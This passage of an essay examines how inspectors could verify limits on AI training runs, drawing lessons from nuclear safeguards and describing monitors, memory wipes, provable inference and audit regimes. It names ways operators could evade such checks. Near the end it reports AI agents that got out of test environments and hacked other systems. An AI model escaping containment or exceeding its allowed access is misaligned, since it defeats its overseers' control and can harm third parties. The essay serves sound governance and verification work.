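Random sampling works well for large training runs because they produce so many records. Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 H100s would produce about 69 million records in 90 days. If inspectors re-ran one in every ten million records, chosen at random, they would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one from that run.

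The calculation assumes that the run used tapped chips and that re-running a false record always exposes it. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so operators would have to make the results repeatable or record enough detail to explain the differences. Even so, inspectors would be in a better position than those at a large reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide enough plutonium for many bombs.

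Sampling is a good safeguard against staged visits like those at Dimona. The operator of a tapped data centre would have to commit to every record before knowing which ones inspectors would choose, so it could not prepare for a particular visit.

However, the method would not reveal hidden computing, the equivalent of Dimona's underground plant, because the devices record only the cables they are attached to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a related design, does not cover undeclared computing either. The low-trust draft tries to limit the problem by having cameras, sensors or guards watch the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, and by having inspectors check random samples of the equipment. Governments that worried about spying during brief nuclear inspections may find permanent foreign monitoring of their data centres even harder to accept.

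The draft also aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet met these targets at a full-sized data centre.

### Running models or training them

Governments would also have to decide what the checks should establish. One option is "inference only", where a site runs permitted models but trains none. Scher and Thiergart suggest a fairly simple way to enforce this. Inspectors would let chips exchange data quickly within small groups, perhaps of 128, but slow down every connection between groups. The slow connections could still carry text for users, which takes up little room, but would hold up the large updates that chips must constantly exchange to train a large model together.

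The other option is to let training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that this is probably harder to verify. But Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference alone, because governments may want an agreement that allows some training.

The boundary between training models and running them is also not sharp, because developers train new models partly on the output of existing ones. A site that only runs models can therefore produce training data for use elsewhere. Inspectors would have to track that output, much as nuclear inspectors had to track spent fuel after it left the reactor.

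### False alarms and innocent explanations

A failed check could mean cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. The low-trust draft argues that the threat of detection will deter much less if governments can always blame a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every malfunction as a violation. It therefore calls for extensive testing of the checks before use, to learn which false alarms are common. It also calls for a fixed procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until both sides can tell whether the failure was an error or deliberate.

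Nuclear inspectors have long faced delays in resolving their suspicions. Iran took months to drop its claim that missing uranium gas had leaked through faulty valves. An inquiry into a suspicious training run would have to move much faster, because the developer could finish the model and copy it in that time.

### What engineers have built and measured

A year before most of these tests, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including the amount of computing power, its location and how it is split between training and inference. Experiments have since supported parts of that claim, mostly on a very small scale.

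One of the most encouraging proposed checks measures the electric current supplied to a chip. Researchers had not systematically tested earlier methods against operators who tried to disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) begins such testing. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor outside the chip and fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, with no examples of training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, a continuous version of the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

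The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if each of 32,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 3,600 an hour. They could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large run would set off thousands, but that method would also need testing.

Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the first recording, which inspectors make to capture what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without giving any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, for the same reason they had to check North Korea's first declaration of plutonium.

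A second line of work tries to establish what is in a computer's memory. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes how an inspector could make an operator erase everything in it. The operator fills the memory with data calculated from a number that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the correct answers arrive in time, the memory must have been full of this data, which leaves almost no room for a half-trained model. The operator has to wipe the whole system at once, because otherwise it could move data from one part to another.

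The firm demonstrated the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured speeds on a modern AI server and estimated from them that wiping a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them, because disks write slowly. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of a data centre's time. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%, which few operators would accept. Amodo Design is looking at ways to keep the disks apart from the chips or wipe them in parallel.

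The third result is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The person checking it does not need to see the model's weights. Anthropic, an AI developer, built a prototype called FlashProve with several outside partners and released the code. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development.

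*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on an open model with 400 billion parameters. The operator takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Producing proofs takes around 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

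Inspectors could reduce the extra work by sampling. If the operator had to prove only one reply in 10,000, chosen afterwards, it would come to about 0.7%. But a proof about a reply cannot show that no other chip was training a model in the meantime. The proofs also depend on the software, and Anthropic cannot promise that the published paper, the formally checked version and the working code all match.

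Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger trials now under way. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to check and re-run work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the system. The red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This is the builders' own account of work in progress, but an independent red team is the right kind of test because it can show how many deliberate attempts to cheat the system would miss. IAEA inspectors rarely learn this about their own methods.

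The field is growing quickly. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on these methods in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo Design reports that on 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The tools for verifying limits on AI training are still not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. The nuclear record supports the conclusion about a shutdown. Inspectors at Yongbyon successfully monitored North Korea's frozen plants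 for eight years, because it is much easier to confirm that a plant is idle than to check what a working one produces. A shutdown would be far more expensive for AI, since the data centres used for training also serve more than a billion users.

### Terms to settle before signing

Technology would address some of the nuclear failures much better than others. The last column lists terms that governments would have to settle in advance, while each still has something to gain from the agreement.

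| Nuclear failure | Proposed answer | What remains open | What to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's hidden plants | Tracking chips from the factory | Chips sold or hidden before tracking starts | A full first inventory, sales records to check it, and access to undeclared buildings |
| Staged visits to Dimona | Random checks of records the operator has already committed to | Computing that bypasses the taps | Who makes, guards and inspects the taps |
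| Lost continuity in Iran | Recounting chips and wiping their memory | What the chips did during the gap, and where any new model went | A cap on each country's chips, and a rule for when monitors lose access |
| North Korea's withdrawal after detection | None | Whether other governments respond | Penalties for leaving, and what happens to the chips |
| Partial coverage in India and Pakistan | Selling chips only to buyers who accept monitoring | Exempt military sites, and chips made at home | The same rules for every large data centre |

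Inspectors could recover from an interruption more easily with chips than they could in Iran. When Iran removed the cameras from its workshops, the agency lost count of the centrifuge rotors Iran was making. Unless a country had its own chip factories, it could not add to its stock of chips in the same way, so returning inspectors could check the chips they found against their earlier list. Either way, inspectors could not reconstruct what the chips had computed, and a wipe would not delete copies of a model stored elsewhere. Because the record of that computing would be lost permanently, a cap on chips would matter as much to an AI agreement as the limit on enriched uranium did to the 2015 deal.

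Iran has also kept inspectors away from its hidden uranium because revealing the location might invite an attack. Governments would have less reason to fear revealing the locations of their largest data centres, since satellite images already show where many of them are. But a country that had dispersed its chips for protection would have the same reason as Iran to keep inspectors away.

No device can stop a country from leaving an agreement after inspectors catch it cheating, as North Korea did. Built-in controls might one day let other governments switch off a country's chips when it leaves, which would make the penalty almost automatic. They would also give those governments power over the country's economy and possibly its armed forces. Baker and colleagues urge caution about checks that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.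 But requiring more approvals makes it more likely that a violator has a friend among the parties, as Iran and Syria did in the Security Council.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project's proposal. It calls the plan only half of a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would make computing visible to each other but has no real decision procedures. This is a strong objection. The IAEA had a board, voting rules and a route to the Security Council long before the first cases arose, and its members still waited more than three years after the exposure of Natanz to report Iran to the Council.

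Partial coverage may be the hardest term to negotiate. If an agreement exempts military data centres, a government can use its inspected chips for business and its exempt ones for a forbidden run, just as India could import fuel for its inspected reactors and keep its own uranium for bombs. Chip exporters could refuse to sell to countries that reject monitoring, but nuclear exporters adopted such a rule too late to stop Israel, India or Pakistan. Scher and Thiergart think export controls could also reduce the number of governments that have to join, because fewer countries would hold large numbers of chips.

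### The legal access that exists now

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the developers of general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission may soon use them. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

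It is less certain how far the powers extend before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law may apply too late to enforce a limit on training, because the developer would already have trained the model.

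The United States relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines implement commitments signed on 29 September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, whereas a state under nuclear safeguards can refuse an individual inspector but cannot choose a different agency.

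Neither arrangement lets inspectors from one country enter data centres in another or covers a government's secret military work. Both could still give auditors practice and create records that a later agreement would need. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues, with medium confidence, that almost any limit short of switching off the chips would need such a system, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

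Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could report their use of AI chips. A company would log every job, with the chip hours it used and the person or program responsible. It would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or research that makes models more capable, and might publish the totals every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want companies to include these figures first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and later in reports where they would face real liability for false statements. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying that law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

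Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6%, but this estimate still needs testing in practice. Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. In their example, an agreement cuts the share of computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and auditors could easily confirm a change of that size. A ban on individual training runs is much harder to check, because 6% of a year's computing at a data centre with 700,000 H100s would be enough for about five runs of 10^26 operations.
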